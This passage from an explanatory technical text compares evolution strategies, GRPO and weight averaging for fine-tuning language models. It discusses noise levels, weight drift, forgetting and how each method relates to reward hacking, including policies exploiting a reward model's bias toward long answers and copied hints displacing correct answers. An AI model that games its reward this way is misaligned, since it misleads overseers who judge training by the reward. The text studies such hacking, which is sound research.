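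Genuine peaks in the objective can be quite narrow. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 800 small Sudoku puzzles, again with 30 perturbed copies per round and a $\sigma$ of 0.001. Partway through training, all the copies began to score below the unperturbed model in nearly every round, yet the unperturbed model kept improving.

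To find out why, they perturbed saved versions of the model 300 times at each of several noise levels. Before training, noise hardly changed the average score. After 500 rounds, copies perturbed at the noise level used in training scored several standard deviations below the original. The model had learned to solve real puzzles, and this skill was more sensitive to noise than the starting model's poor performance. If a habit such as writing long answers is less sensitive than the skill, averaging over perturbed copies would favour the habit.

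The original model can improve even when all its perturbed copies score worse, because random changes to billions of weights all have almost exactly the same length. Every copy therefore loses about the same amount by being that far from the original, and subtracting the population's mean score cancels this shared loss. The remaining differences show which directions are better. Dailey and colleagues confirmed that copies that scored relatively well at a large distance also tended to score relatively well closer to the original, where some of them beat it.

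With a smaller $\sigma$, more copies beat the original, but progress was much slower because the differences between copies were harder to distinguish from noise. Developers therefore have a reason to choose $\sigma$ for speed, and the best value for that may be too small to average out an exploit.

The evolution strategy can favour wide peaks only where the reward's curvature varies. If the curvature is the same everywhere, averaging lowers the reward by the same amount at every point, so $J$ and $R$ have the same slope. The strategy then climbs in the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent, apart from random error.

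Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found a different geometric sign of hacking. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the hacking. These results suggest that hacks can differ from legitimate solutions in weight space, but they concern the path of training, not the width of the peak where training ends.

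A direct test would perturb a hacking policy and an honest one by the same amounts and compare how fast their measured rewards fall.

### Similar accuracy, much larger changes

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared an evolution strategy with GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They trained the model in sequence on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. With 100 rounds per task, the evolution strategy was about as accurate as GRPO, but it moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far.

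Nearly all of this movement was random. In a simplified model by Dailey and colleagues, each round moves the weights a distance $\alpha$ in the useful direction and about $\alpha\sqrt{d/N}$ in directions unrelated to the reward, where $d$ is the number of weights and $N$ is the number of copies. Averaging more copies reduces only the unrelated movement. With 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the unrelated movement is about 11,500 times the useful movement.

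Useless steps in different rounds point in unrelated directions, so over $T$ rounds they add up to a distance of about $\alpha\sqrt{dT/N}$. With the settings Hoy and colleagues used, this formula gives 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, close to the 87.3 and 173.0 they measured.

The method still works because most directions hardly affect the trained task, but the drift can damage other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. But on a test of instruction following, scores rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with an evolution strategy progressively lost earlier skills, and that their weights changed about 1,000 times as much as with GRPO.

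Qiu and colleagues took the low KL divergence in their experiment as a sign that the evolution strategy preserves the model's behaviour, but Hoy and colleagues found that it does not always do so. After training on mathematics, the model's answers to chemistry questions had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.62 with the evolution strategy and 0.01 with GRPO. With a learned reward model, such drift could lead a policy to produce text that the reward model scores less reliably.

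They also mixed the final weights of the two methods in various proportions. The mixtures performed about as well as the original models, and sometimes better. On these tasks, the two methods seem to have ended up in different parts of one broad region of good solutions. This gives little support to the idea that evolution strategies find a fundamentally different kind of solution.

Evolution strategies seem to preserve more variety than reinforcement learning. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct. With about three or more attempts, evolution strategies generally solved more problems than reinforcement learning did. With many attempts, reinforcement learning did worse than no training for some models. Preserving variety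 matters when several answers are equally good. The experiment doesn't test reward hacking, however, because its rewards came from checking answers.

The accuracy advantage is less certain. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *DART-ES* that GRPO beat the standard evolution strategy on all five models they trained on school mathematics, with an average accuracy of 73.3 percent against 72.1 percent. *Hyper-ES* (2026) makes the stronger claim that direct evolution strategies are "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

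Sun and colleagues also ran one experiment with a learned reward model. The standard evolution strategy raised the average score on three separate benchmarks from 34.1 to 36.1 percent, so it didn't ruin the policy. They gave no reinforcement learning result and didn't measure hacking, so it remains unknown whether evolution strategies exploit a reward model less than reinforcement learning does.

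### Averaging trained policies

Developers can also train several policies separately and then average their weights. Rame and colleagues, who had averaged reward models in WARM, did this in WARP (2024). They trained several policies from the same starting model, merged their weights, moved the result part of the way back towards the starting model, and began another cycle from there. During training, the KL penalty compared each policy with a running average of its own earlier weights.

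In experiments with Google's Gemma models, WARP reached higher rewards than ordinary training at the same KL divergence. Google later used an improved version of WARP to train Gemma 3.

Merging policies, like averaging reward models, reduces only what differs between them. If the policies all learned to write longer answers from the same reward model, the merged policy will probably do so too. Moving the merged policy back towards the starting model weakens this tendency but also weakens real improvements, much as a stronger KL penalty does.

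If the merged policy earns a higher reward at the same KL divergence, it may be giving better answers, or it may be exploiting the reward model's biases with less change to its behaviour.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

Evolution strategies and GRPO both standardize scores. GRPO does this separately for the responses to each prompt, while an evolution strategy first averages each perturbed model's scores over all the prompts in a batch and then standardizes the averages.

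Suppose four perturbed copies of a model score 0.800, 0.802, 0.804 and 0.806 on one prompt, and 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on another. If an evolution strategy averages each copy's two scores and then standardizes the averages, the results are 1.33, −1.35, 0.45 and −0.44. Standardizing the second prompt's scores alone gives 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 and −0.45, so the tiny gaps on the first prompt have almost no influence. GRPO would give both prompts equal weight, because it standardizes scores within each prompt. But an evolution strategy also enlarges meaningless gaps when the copies' average scores over the whole batch are almost equal.

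When rewards are only right or wrong, all the perturbed copies can get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that round. Cho and Han argue in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that this largely explains why some researchers need about 30 copies while others, using continuous rewards, manage with a population of one. A reward model would rarely give copies the same score, even if they were equally good.

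A large batch reduces the effect of errors that are specific to single prompts. If a reward model scores Djokovic higher than Halep as an example of a Wimbledon winner, though both are correct, the perturbed copy that answers "Djokovic" gets an undeserved advantage on that prompt, but unrelated errors on other prompts tend to cancel it. A large batch doesn't cancel a bias toward long answers, because that bias favors the wordier copy on every prompt.

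Suppose two copies of a model are equally good, but one is slightly wordier. On each prompt, their scores differ by a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds 0.05 points to the longer answer's score.

| Prompts in the batch | Chance that the long-winded copy scores higher |
|---|---|
| 2 | 53% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 400 | 84% |
| 800 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 99% |

The optimizer chooses almost at random with two prompts, but with 2,000 it almost always picks the long-winded copy, which is no better. The larger batch is still useful because it would make a real difference in quality just as easy to detect, but it does not protect against a bias that all the prompts share.

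The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, where an update combines the effects of many prompts.

Changing the prompts between updates matters, as does having many of them. Errors specific to particular prompts act like fresh noise if every update uses new prompts, but the policy can learn them if training keeps reusing one fixed set. The experiment on short answers used only two training prompts, so almost nothing kept the policy from learning their errors.

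An exploit that works on every prompt can spread quickly. In Moya and colleagues' experiments, copied hints had almost entirely replaced correct answers after 320 responses to 40 prompts.
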